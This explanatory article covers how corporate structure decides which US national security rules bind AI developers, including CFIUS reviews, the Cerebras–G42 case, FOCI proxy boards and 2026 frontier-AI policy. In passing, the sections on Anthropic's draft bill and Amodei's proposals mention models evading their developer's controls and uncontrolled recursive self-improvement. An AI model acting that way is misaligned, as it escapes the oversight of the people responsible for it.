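# Corporate restructuring by AI developers under national security regulation

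## How a company's structure decides which security rules apply

Corporate restructuring is any change in a company's legal form, ownership or internal organization, such as a merger, a new subsidiary or a move of headquarters. National security regulation is the set of rules a government uses to try to keep sensitive technology, data and military work away from hostile states. Most of these rules apply according to legal facts about a company, many of which the company can change by restructuring. Developers of artificial intelligence often encounter the rules because they raise money abroad, sell to armies, run data centers in several countries, and build systems with both military and civilian uses.

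A company is legally separate from its shareholders, and a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent. Each has its own directors, contracts and licenses. Two companies can therefore train the same kind of model on the same chips but have different obligations to the government, because a foreign fund holds a stake in one or because the other has a contract with an intelligence agency. A restructuring can change a company's obligations even if its engineers and model stay where they are.

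### Four triggers

Four facts about a developer bring most of the rules into play: its owners, its customers, its location and its scale.

Ownership matters because an owner may be able to see a company's technology or steer its decisions. If a foreign state's investment fund bought a tenth of an American AI laboratory and a seat on its board, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency government body, could review the purchase for national security risk. CFIUS can clear a deal, attach binding conditions in a mitigation agreement, or refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it. In June 2026 the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that data centers and agentic AI (programs that plan and carry out a series of tasks on their own) had become top concerns for the committee's security experts. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads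 CFIUS, said in the same report that AI was going into almost every product, which made it hard to examine as a standalone technology. If so, the committee's interest in AI extends well beyond the few companies that train the largest models.

A developer's customers affect which security rules apply mainly when the customer is the government. A developer can sell a chatbot to hospitals without any security clearance, but it needs a facility clearance before its staff can work on secret military plans. This clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees the companies that hold one.

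A company's ownership also affects whether it can do classified work. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest's power over it could expose classified information or harm classified work. Such a company cannot get or keep a clearance unless it agrees with the government on a way to contain that power. Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS, told MLex that foreign investment even in companies that only supply makers of military technology was drawing more attention. The government can also refuse to buy from a company. In 2026, the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from defense contracts.

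A company's own location and its parent's both affect which export controls apply to it. These controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them, and the Commerce Department runs the ones that matter most to AI. An American developer may need a US license to ship advanced chips even to its own data center abroad. The rules for advanced chips also consider where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so they still apply if a Chinese company orders through a subsidiary in Singapore. The US restricts investment abroad as well. FTI Consulting's *Navigating National Security Risks in AI-Related Investments* (2025) describes an Outbound Investment Security Program that prohibits some American investments in AI abroad. The consultancy expected such controls to outlast the Trump administration's general push to deregulate AI, partly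 because only Congress could repeal some of the underlying powers.

Scale means how capable or large a developer's models are and how big its business is. Frontier-AI laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and typically require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A startup that trains a small model to read invoices falls outside California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, while a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is subject to the law's strictest duties. These laws single out frontier developers partly for security reasons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists cyber offense, biological misuse and autonomy among the threats to national security in its blueprint for federal rules. California's revenue test counts the combined revenue of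 a developer and its affiliates, so a developer cannot get below the $500 million threshold by moving its products into a sister company.

Legislators and agencies have also been making it harder to escape security rules by changing owners alone. PYMNTS's *AI Expands the National Security Rulebook for Tech* describes a shift from rules about foreign owners to "ownership-neutral" rules about data, software and supply chains. Its main examples are the Commerce Department's supply chain regulations for information technology and the Justice Department's Data Security Program, both of which can bind a wholly American company that deals with certain foreign partners. A developer could buy out every foreign shareholder and still be subject to both. David Plotinsky, a lawyer at Morgan Lewis, interprets these programs as a signal that companies should stop dealing with risky countries and vendors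 altogether.

### The controls that developers now anticipate

A large restructuring can take a year or more, so a company planning one has to guess at future rules as well as consider current ones. Frontier developers have mostly had to guess about rules on scale, the area federal law covers least.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies can examine the security risks of the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release. He had postponed a signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead, according to Fortune (2026). Participation is voluntary, and NOTUS quoted a line in the order denying that it authorizes any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early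 Government Access* (2026) still suggested that companies consider leaving room for a 30-day government access period in their release schedules. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned of layered obligations from federal, state and international bodies, and of considerable uncertainty until agencies settle the procedures.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The signatories were Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out, the two-page text has four layers:

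- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

The last of these is itself a matter of corporate structure, so for a company without such a committee, compliance means a small reorganization.

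The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The softest deadline is for the board committee, which companies "will aim to" have meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start work a month before there is a settled standard to audit against.

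The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI legislation soon. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever stronger successors), and government authority over the pace of frontier development. One speed limit would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model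 to help build the next. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the scheme unilaterally, and it has reportedly delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Outside Anthropic, the proposals met a chilly reception, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

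Anthropic's more detailed text is a draft bill that Politico obtained and published on October 16. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that its thresholds are based on scale, with 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, and $500 million in revenue, the same as California's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A court order could last 45 days. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of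 finishing their assessment. The laboratories could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

The bill would also override some state AI laws, and safety advocates objected strongly. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that within days the company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

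The legal force of all these measures differs a good deal:

| Measure | What triggers it | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS review | Foreign investment in a US business | Binding |
| Facility clearance and FOCI rules | Classified work | Binding on companies that take such work |
| Export controls | Destination, end user, parent's headquarters | Binding |
| Outbound Investment Security Program | US investment in countries of concern | Binding |
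| Data Security Program | Sensitive data and certain foreign parties | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | Binding state law |
| June 2026 executive order | Model capability | Voluntary for developers |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | Voluntary, with target dates |
| Amodei's five principles | Chiefly model capability | Proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Computing power and revenue | Draft |

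Federal rules based on a developer's owners, customers and location are already binding. The only binding rule based on scale is a state law, and Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard. So a developer that wants to change its federal security obligations by restructuring has to do so mainly by changing its owners, customers or location.

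### How to judge a motive

A company may restructure for reasons unrelated to security rules, even when the restructuring changes which rules apply to it. Companies reorganize to raise money, cut taxes, limit liability or settle disputes among founders, and a single transaction often serves several of these purposes. Evidence about motive varies in strength.

A company's stated purpose is the reason it gives in a press release or in testimony. It is worth recording, but companies choose these reasons with an audience in mind. The documentary record consists of contracts, securities filings, regulators' decisions and court exhibits, which show what the parties agreed, when, and sometimes what they feared. Inference is what outsiders conclude from timing or from who gained. It can be right, but it is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because a change that eases a security problem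 will usually have had some commercial advantage too. A claim that a company restructured because of a security rule is well supported only when the documents connect the two.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The conversion followed in 2025. OpenAI said its reason was to raise capital, because it needed far more money than it had once imagined and investors wanted ordinary shares.

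SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, disclosed in spring 2025 that its commitment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, held up the plan. They supervise charities and were examining whether charitable assets were passing into private hands. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and the power to appoint its board. Delaware's terms also left a safety committee under the nonprofit with authority to halt the release of a model. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued OpenAI and owned a competitor, attributed the change to private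 enrichment, which is an inference.

None of this is evidence that CFIUS, export controls or classified work caused the restructuring. Charity law delayed and reshaped one of the largest restructurings by any AI developer, and it led to a safety condition that no federal security rule imposed at the time. The conversion did, however, affect foreign ownership, on which some security rules depend. Ordinary shares are easier to sell to investors abroad than capped interests, and SoftBank became one of the largest holders. A company that restructures only to raise money may therefore gain a foreign shareholder that the government wants to examine.

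## Accepting conditions on foreign investment: the CFIUS record

When a developer sells shares to a foreign investor, filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary. The law requires a filing for some investments in companies that make critical technologies, a category that largely follows export controls, and for some purchases by buyers in which a foreign government holds a substantial interest. Companies file many other deals by choice because clearance brings a safe harbor, which means CFIUS and the president will not reopen the deal unless somebody misstated the facts or materially breached a mitigation agreement. The committee can review an unfiled deal years after it closes.

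### From filing to decision

The parties file either a short declaration or a full notice. After a declaration, the committee has 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a notice, start a review of its own, or tell the parties that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. In 2025, CFIUS assessed 140 declarations, clearing 92 and requesting full notices for 36. It also accepted 207 notices, for a total of 347 transactions.

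A notice starts a 45-day review. If the agencies need longer, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. They opened investigations for 114 of the 207 notices. If CFIUS refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. Almost everything before that announcement is secret. With few exceptions, the law forbids the committee even to disclose that a company has filed, so the public history of an AI case depends on what the company told its investors or what reporters found out.

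Cases can run well past those limits. The clock starts only once CFIUS accepts a notice, and it stops when the committee's funding lapses, as it did for six weeks from October 2025. Parties that cannot agree on terms with the agencies in time ask to withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. Companies withdrew 61 of the 2025 notices and refiled 51 of them, mostly because CFIUS had told them their deal posed a security risk and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions.

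Companies abandoned the other ten deals, three of them for commercial reasons. In the remaining seven, CFIUS either could find no conditions that would address the risk or proposed conditions that the parties refused.

Two more cases each ended with a presidential order to undo a purchase. CFIUS does not name them in its annual report, but two of Trump's orders fit the description. One required the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, a maker of video displays that it bought in 2020. The other required HieFo to give up a chip business that it bought from Emcore in 2024. Neither buyer had filed with CFIUS before closing. Treasury staff look for unfiled deals in press reports, commercial databases, tips and intelligence. In 2025 they found thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

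### Keeping a stake too passive to review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, and it judges control by what the owner can decide, with no fixed percentage. Congress widened its powers in 2018. It can now also review a small stake in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake comes with any of these rights:

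- access to technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- a say, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

A developer that wants foreign money without a CFIUS review sells non-voting shares, offers no board seat and gives the investor only financial information. Some foreign investors become limited partners in a fund that Americans manage, which can also avoid a review. A stake outside the committee's jurisdiction requires no monitor, audit or agreement with the government.

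Anthropic has used this approach. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling non-voting Anthropic shares, with the largest block going to an Abu Dhabi fund, and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In a staff memo that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei proposed taking Gulf money as a narrow financial investment, but conceded that the hope of more money in later rounds could give such investors some soft power. Changing the share class would not remove that influence.

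### Cerebras and G42

The best-documented AI case concerns Cerebras Systems, a California company that makes very large chips for training and running AI models. Group 42 (G42), an Abu Dhabi AI company, provided more than 80 percent of Cerebras's revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025), and planned to buy more than 22 million of its shares. Cerebras disclosed the arrangement in September 2024, when it filed to go public.

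Cerebras's prospectus described a $335 million share purchase that G42 was to complete by April 15, 2025. The two companies had voluntarily notified CFIUS when the shares still carried voting rights, NBC Miami reported. They later changed the agreement to give G42 non-voting shares and withdrew the notice. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras may postpone IPO as US government investigates potential AI tech transfer* reports that they argued the change exempted the deal from review.

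The case stayed open for months anyway, and the share sale stalled. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reports that several lawyers who handle CFIUS matters said G42's past ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had made approval politically risky. National security lawyers also said the committee's staff might have become more cautious while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting thousands of federal jobs. These are informed guesses by outsiders about the committee's motives.

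On March 31, 2025, Cerebras said that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. It is unclear from that phrase whether the committee accepted the argument about non-voting shares or found G42's investment safe, so other developers cannot treat the case as a precedent for that argument. Converting the shares did not, however, end the government's interest quickly.

CFIUS can account for only about six of the nineteen months between Cerebras's first public filing and the sale of its shares. Cerebras withdrew its registration later in 2025 and filed confidentially for a new listing months afterwards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026). Cerebras (2026) announced the public filing on April 17. The registration took effect on May 13, and Cerebras priced its shares at $185 each.

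It is less clear what happened to G42's purchase. In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras described three classes of shares, of which only Class N had no votes. No Class N shares were outstanding at the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a completed purchase of non-voting shares, though G42 could have bought shares in some other form. G42 was still an important customer, listed alongside OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi.

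According to the prospectus, OpenAI, an American company, holds a warrant for about 33 million non-voting Class N shares, subject to conditions, so Cerebras evidently had reasons besides national security to create the class. Each Class N share can also convert into a voting Class A share, so how passive a foreign holding would be depends on who may convert the shares and when.

The share class also did not address G42's role as a buyer of chips. Cerebras needs a license or an exception to export its systems, and it warned investors that it might not get every license it needs. The government therefore keeps some control over what an Abu Dhabi customer receives, regardless of that customer's stake in Cerebras.

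### The forced sale at Rain AI

In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in Rain AI, a Californian startup designing energy-saving AI chips. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced the fund to sell its shares after a CFIUS review, and that Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, had bought them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early personal investor in Rain.

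No public filing confirms the reasons or the terms. Rain was a private company with no duty to publish them, and CFIUS announced nothing. Comparing the two cases gives too little evidence to conclude that non-voting shares saved G42's plan and would have saved Prosperity7's stake. The investors came from different countries, the committee decided under different presidents, and one review took place before the money changed hands and the other after.

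A buyer who files with CFIUS before paying can renegotiate or walk away if the committee objects, but one who has already paid may have to sell to whoever is available. The startup then loses a backer it may have counted on for its next round.

### What the conditions require

The terms of a mitigation agreement depend on the risk. If CFIUS fears that technology will leak to the investor, it may forbid the company to share particular designs, restrict access to facilities or systems, require approval before foreign nationals visit, or make the two firms run separate computer networks, an approach that TikTok took unusually far. Other terms keep facilities, equipment or data in the United States, stop the investor from increasing its stake without consent, or require the company to keep supplying the government for a set period. Some strict agreements have approved US citizens exercise the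 foreign owner's votes.

CFIUS conditions on foreign investment in an AI developer would naturally cover its training code, its users' data and its model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it.

Agreements also put a security officer in the company to check daily compliance and a security director on its board to make sure the board's decisions follow the agreement. The agencies interview and approve both. They can visit sites, inspect records and question staff. They may also require an outside auditor to examine a set period, or an outside monitor to work with the company continuously and report back. The company hires and pays these outsiders, but the agencies can reject a nominee and comment on the work plan. Using outside monitors saves agency staff time, but the monitors depend on the company for their fees. This may be why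 CFIUS now requires security officers, monitors and auditors to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.

Treasury names the agencies that monitor each agreement. Since 2019 it has nearly always named itself, alongside a department with relevant expertise. The Department of Defense was monitoring the most agreements at the end of 2022.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this system between September 2022 and January 2024. For GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), the auditors analyzed Treasury's data on every agreement active or terminated between 2000 and 2022. They interviewed officials and read internal guidance at the five agencies that monitored the most agreements: Treasury, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice. They also read 19 agreements closely. Those 19 do not represent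 the whole, as GAO stressed, but they give a rare view of documents that the public never sees:

| Provision | Agreements out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Company must hire staff who meet set criteria | 17 |
| Government may enter and inspect | 16 |
| Company must write specific policies or procedures | 11 |
| Company must hire an outside auditor or monitor | 8 |

One of them gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to live in the United States, hold no second nationality and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance.

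The number of active agreements rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, roughly quadrupling in the last decade of that period. Staffing also grew, but not fast enough to meet the agencies' own targets. Defense officials wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. Treasury officials thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements they made one about every three years. Energy officials sometimes declined to lead on agreements in their own field because they lacked staff.

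Agreements about data and information security took more work than agreements about supply. The four supply agreements in the sample all contained the same two general duties, to keep making the product and to warn the government of certain changes. The five about data or information security generally added technical restrictions. An agreement covering investment in an AI developer would probably be of the more laborious kind.

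GAO also found that CFIUS had no written process for reaching the unanimous consent it needs to fine anyone. Officials said this had strained staff and delayed action. Most mitigation agreements have no end date. The law requires Treasury and the lead agency to review them periodically and end those that no longer serve a purpose, but GAO found that the committee had no common method for doing this, and requests to end an agreement typically took many months.

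Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations and has since carried out three. It documented the purpose of its larger monitoring team, began regular interagency meetings on staffing in June 2025, and agreed with the other CFIUS members to review every agreement for possible termination every two years. The other two recommendations concern whether CFIUS can punish breaches promptly and whether it has enough staff to detect them. As of April 2025, Treasury had drafted enforcement procedures but the committee had not agreed to them, and Treasury's analysis of staffing needs was unfinished.

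### Fines

For most of its history, CFIUS rarely issued fines. By October 2023 it had publicly reported two penalties for breaking mitigation terms: $1 million in 2018, for repeated breaches that included missing security policies and inadequate reports, and $750,000 in 2019, for failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data. According to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024), it then disclosed four fines for 2023 alone, all for breaches of material terms. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* puts the 2024 total at five, four for breaches and one for misstatements in a filing.

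The largest penalty by far was $60 million against T-Mobile, which Treasury announced in August 2024. CFIUS had authority over T-Mobile because its parent, Deutsche Telekom, is German, and the company signed a mitigation agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with a rival, Sprint. According to Treasury, T-Mobile violated the agreement in 2020 and 2021 by failing to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and by being slow to report some of the incidents. The company blamed technical problems in combining its systems with Sprint's.

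Treasury described a second 2024 case without naming the company. Its majority shareholders had removed all the independent directors, which left the company without a security director and the board's security committee unable to function. The penalty was $8.5 million. Owners who can remove directors can disable a safeguard that depends on the board, and in this case the government acted only after they had done so.

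Penalties of this size were possible because the cap was $250,000 per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In November 2024, Treasury issued a rule raising the fixed figure to $5 million. It had proposed the increase that April, shortly before GAO published its audit (Gibson Dunn, *Proposed Regulations and Recent GAO Report Signal Increased CFIUS Enforcement*). The rule also lets the committee demand more information, including from third parties, and set deadlines in talks over conditions (Fenwick, *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active Despite Decrease*).

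CFIUS reported no fines for 2025, but it reported two formal findings that companies had broken the mandatory filing rule and noted that many breaches of agreements lead to no penalty. A year without fines is weak evidence of leniency or of good behavior, because fines come long after the conduct they punish. In 2024, for example, T-Mobile paid a fine for violations in 2020 and 2021.

### The turn against open-ended agreements

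On February 21, 2025, the White House issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum on how the government should treat investment to and from foreign countries. It criticized "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements and called instead for concrete actions that a company can complete by a set time, such as selling a sensitive business unit.

The policy treats investors differently according to their country. It promises a fast track for investors from allied states, and Treasury has since started a pilot program that collects information from such investors before they file. It aims to end open-ended agreements for investment from adversary countries. It also welcomes passive investment from any country, provided the shares carry no voting rights, governance rights or access to private technology. Cerebras and G42 had chosen a similar structure. Cerebras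 settled with CFIUS five weeks after the policy was issued, although nothing public connects the two events.

The committee's figures for the first year under the policy look like this beside the last year of the Biden administration:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Notices withdrawn during investigation | 49 | 58 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 16 | 15 |
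| Notices with any measure or condition | 25 | 25 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year end | 242 | 234 |
| Agreements and conditions terminated | 25 | 23 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Fines | 5 | None reported |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |

Most figures in the table changed little. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) pointed out that the share of notices cleared with mitigation had already fallen from about 15 percent in 2023 to about 8 percent in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The law firm cautioned that the data do not show that the policy caused the decline.

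The only sharp change is the fall in site visits. MLex reported in September 2026 that 2024 was the exception, and that the other four years from 2021 to 2025 averaged 39 visits, almost exactly the 2025 figure. On that reading, inspection has returned to normal. But agencies told GAO that they were missing their own targets when visits were at roughly that level. With 234 agreements in force, 40 visits amount to about one for every six agreements.

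Colin Costello, a lawyer at Freshfields who formerly represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS, told MLex that the administration wants fewer long agreements and more immediate solutions. He called some old ones "zombie" agreements, which guard against risks that have faded or that other rules now cover. If he is right, ending these agreements would remove no needed protection and would free case officers to work on more important ones. He expected the two administrations to differ much less in how they punish violations.

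Fewer agreements would mean lighter control if CFIUS is clearing, without conditions, the deals that no longer get one, but not if it is letting them fail. The public figures don't separate these outcomes, but they suggest that Chinese buyers had trouble getting approval. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada were the top three countries when CFIUS counted each transaction only once. Chinese buyers must therefore have refiled the same deals repeatedly.

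The most likely reading is that control is becoming lighter for investors from friendly countries and stricter for investors from adversary countries, who used to be able to get conditional approval by signing long-term agreements. An American AI developer with a Gulf or Japanese investor would gain from this change, while one with a Chinese investor would more often face a choice between a sale and a refusal.

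The administration still uses permanent conditions, however. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel. Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal in June, subject to a mitigation agreement and a "golden share", a single share that gives the government special powers instead of a normal economic stake. Without the president's consent, US Steel cannot move its headquarters or legal home abroad, shift production out of the country, cut promised investment, or close certain plants before set dates. The government also appoints a director. Trump holds these rights while he is in office, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

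In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its chief executive that Trump would use the government's golden share in the company to prevent it, according to The Wall Street Journal. Agencies enforcing an ordinary agreement must first establish a breach and then agree on a penalty, whereas under the golden share the president can withhold consent. No AI developer is known to have accepted such a share as a condition of foreign investment. One that did would be giving the president a veto with no end date, the kind of open-ended commitment that the administration's February 2025 investment policy set out to avoid.

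## Insulating foreign owners from classified work: proxy boards and security agreements

DCSA decides whether a company with a foreign owner can do classified work, even if CFIUS has approved the deal. The two reviews run in parallel with different time limits. If the company and DCSA cannot agree on how to limit the owner's power, DCSA can recommend that CFIUS investigate the whole deal. DCSA's concern is narrower than that of CFIUS, and its agreements protect classified information, the contracts that depend on it and some export-controlled technology.

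### The FOCI test

Under the federal rule *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, available on eCFR, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could put classified information or contracts at risk. The power can come from shares, a contract or a say in choosing directors, and it counts even if it has never been used. Foreign interests include governments, businesses organized under foreign law and individuals who are not US citizens or nationals.

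The company supplies most of the evidence through Standard Form 328, a questionnaire it completes when it seeks a clearance and updates when its answers change. Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328* counts nine questions in the February 2026 version, and one "yes" is enough for DCSA to open a review. The ownership question applies when foreign ownership reaches 5 percent. Another applies if a single foreign customer provides 5 percent of revenue, or if foreign customers together provide 15 percent. Cerebras would have had to answer "yes" to the revenue question if it had sought a clearance while G42 was its main customer, even if G42 had never tried to buy a share.

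No percentage of foreign ownership is decisive by itself, because DCSA also considers how sensitive the information is, whether the parties have a record of espionage or illegal technology transfer, who the ultimate parent is, and whether a foreign government owns any part of the investor. If the concern is a foreign loan or a dominant foreign customer, the company may be able to resolve it by repaying the debt or finding other buyers.

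The companion rule for contractors, also in the eCFR, is more lenient with companies that already have a clearance than with applicants. Cleared companies can usually keep their clearance while they negotiate in good faith, provided nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. If they will not negotiate or carry out acceptable measures, DCSA invalidates the clearance, and they cannot win new classified contracts. If no measure would remove the danger, DCSA revokes the clearance.

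### Five ways to contain an owner

When the foreign interest is an owner, DCSA chooses one or more of five instruments. An inside director represents the foreign owner and has no clearance. An outside director is a DCSA-approved US citizen who has a clearance and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. The table is based on the rules and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, which gives the sample percentages.

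| Instrument | When it applies | Board | What the owner keeps | Classified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The stake is too small to elect a director (example: 10 percent) | No foreign representative | Its shares, but no post that could influence classified work | No added limit |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a seat but not control (example: 25 percent) | At least one outside director, plus the owner's inside director | A direct voice in the business | No added limit |
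| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, one or two inside directors | A direct voice in the business, with a minority of seats | The most sensitive categories may need a special finding |
| Proxy agreement | Same | Three proxy holders, plus directors they elect | Legal title, profits and a veto over a few major decisions | No added limit |
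| Voting trust | Same | Three trustees, plus directors they elect | Profits and the same vetoes, but not legal title | No added limit |

In a board resolution, the directors identify the foreign shareholder and its shares, certify that they can keep the shareholder away from classified information, and renew that certification every year. *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, by the compliance consultancy ISI, describes a stricter version, the special board resolution, as the most common remedy in DCSA's portfolio. Most companies with some foreign ownership therefore never have to change their board members.

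The special security agreement has the most complicated limits on access. It allows work at the Secret level, but a company may need a national interest determination, DCSA's finding that access is consistent with US national security, before it can see "proscribed information": Top Secret documents, intelligence about sources and methods, special access programs, communications security and nuclear weapons data. The director of national intelligence, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department must each agree for the categories they control, and they have 30 days to answer. In 2018 Congress dropped this requirement for certain companies with owners in Britain, Canada and Australia.

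A proxy agreement needs no such finding, because the owner has given up its votes. Proxy holders run the company without taking instructions from the owner. They need its consent only to sell a substantial part of the assets, pledge assets or stock as security, merge or reorganize, dissolve the company, or file for bankruptcy. The company must also have the structure and finances to survive as a business independent of its owner. A voting trust works almost the same way, except that the trustees hold the shares. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) reports that voting trusts have nearly disappeared, partly because the tax reasons for choosing them no longer apply.

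Every instrument except the board resolution also restricts daily operations. A technology control plan covers what foreign employees and visitors may see, and an electronic communications plan shows which networks the owner can reach. The company generally cannot share premises with its parent and needs approval for shared services. Each year it must report to DCSA, including on any breach, and meet with the agency at least once. Special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts expire after five years.

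In exceptional cases, DCSA can grant a limited clearance without any of these instruments. The clearance covers one narrowly defined contract that the government customer considers essential. A company that a foreign government owns or controls cannot use it to access proscribed information.

### Who picks, pays and removes the directors

Under each of the four agreements, the company creates a permanent board committee called the government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with directors who are cleared officers. They make sure the company follows security rules and investigates violations. The company's security officer advises them. Management selects that officer, but the committee's chair must approve the appointment and any replacement, so executives cannot easily dismiss the officer for reporting a problem.

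Verstein, a law professor, studied these boards through freedom of information requests, archives and interviews with officials, lawyers and directors. Investors choose the outside directors, subject to DCSA's approval, and the company pays them. Except in emergencies, the company's owner can remove a director only with the agency's consent and an approved successor ready. A former senior official could not recall any removals in five years.

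Proxy holders have even more job security. The owner nominates the first proxy holders and negotiates their pay, which stays fixed during their tenure. It can dismiss them only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, after giving DCSA 20 days' notice. When one leaves, the remaining proxy holders choose a successor, and the owner can veto only three candidates. These terms would have prevented the removal of directors that led to CFIUS's $8.5 million fine.

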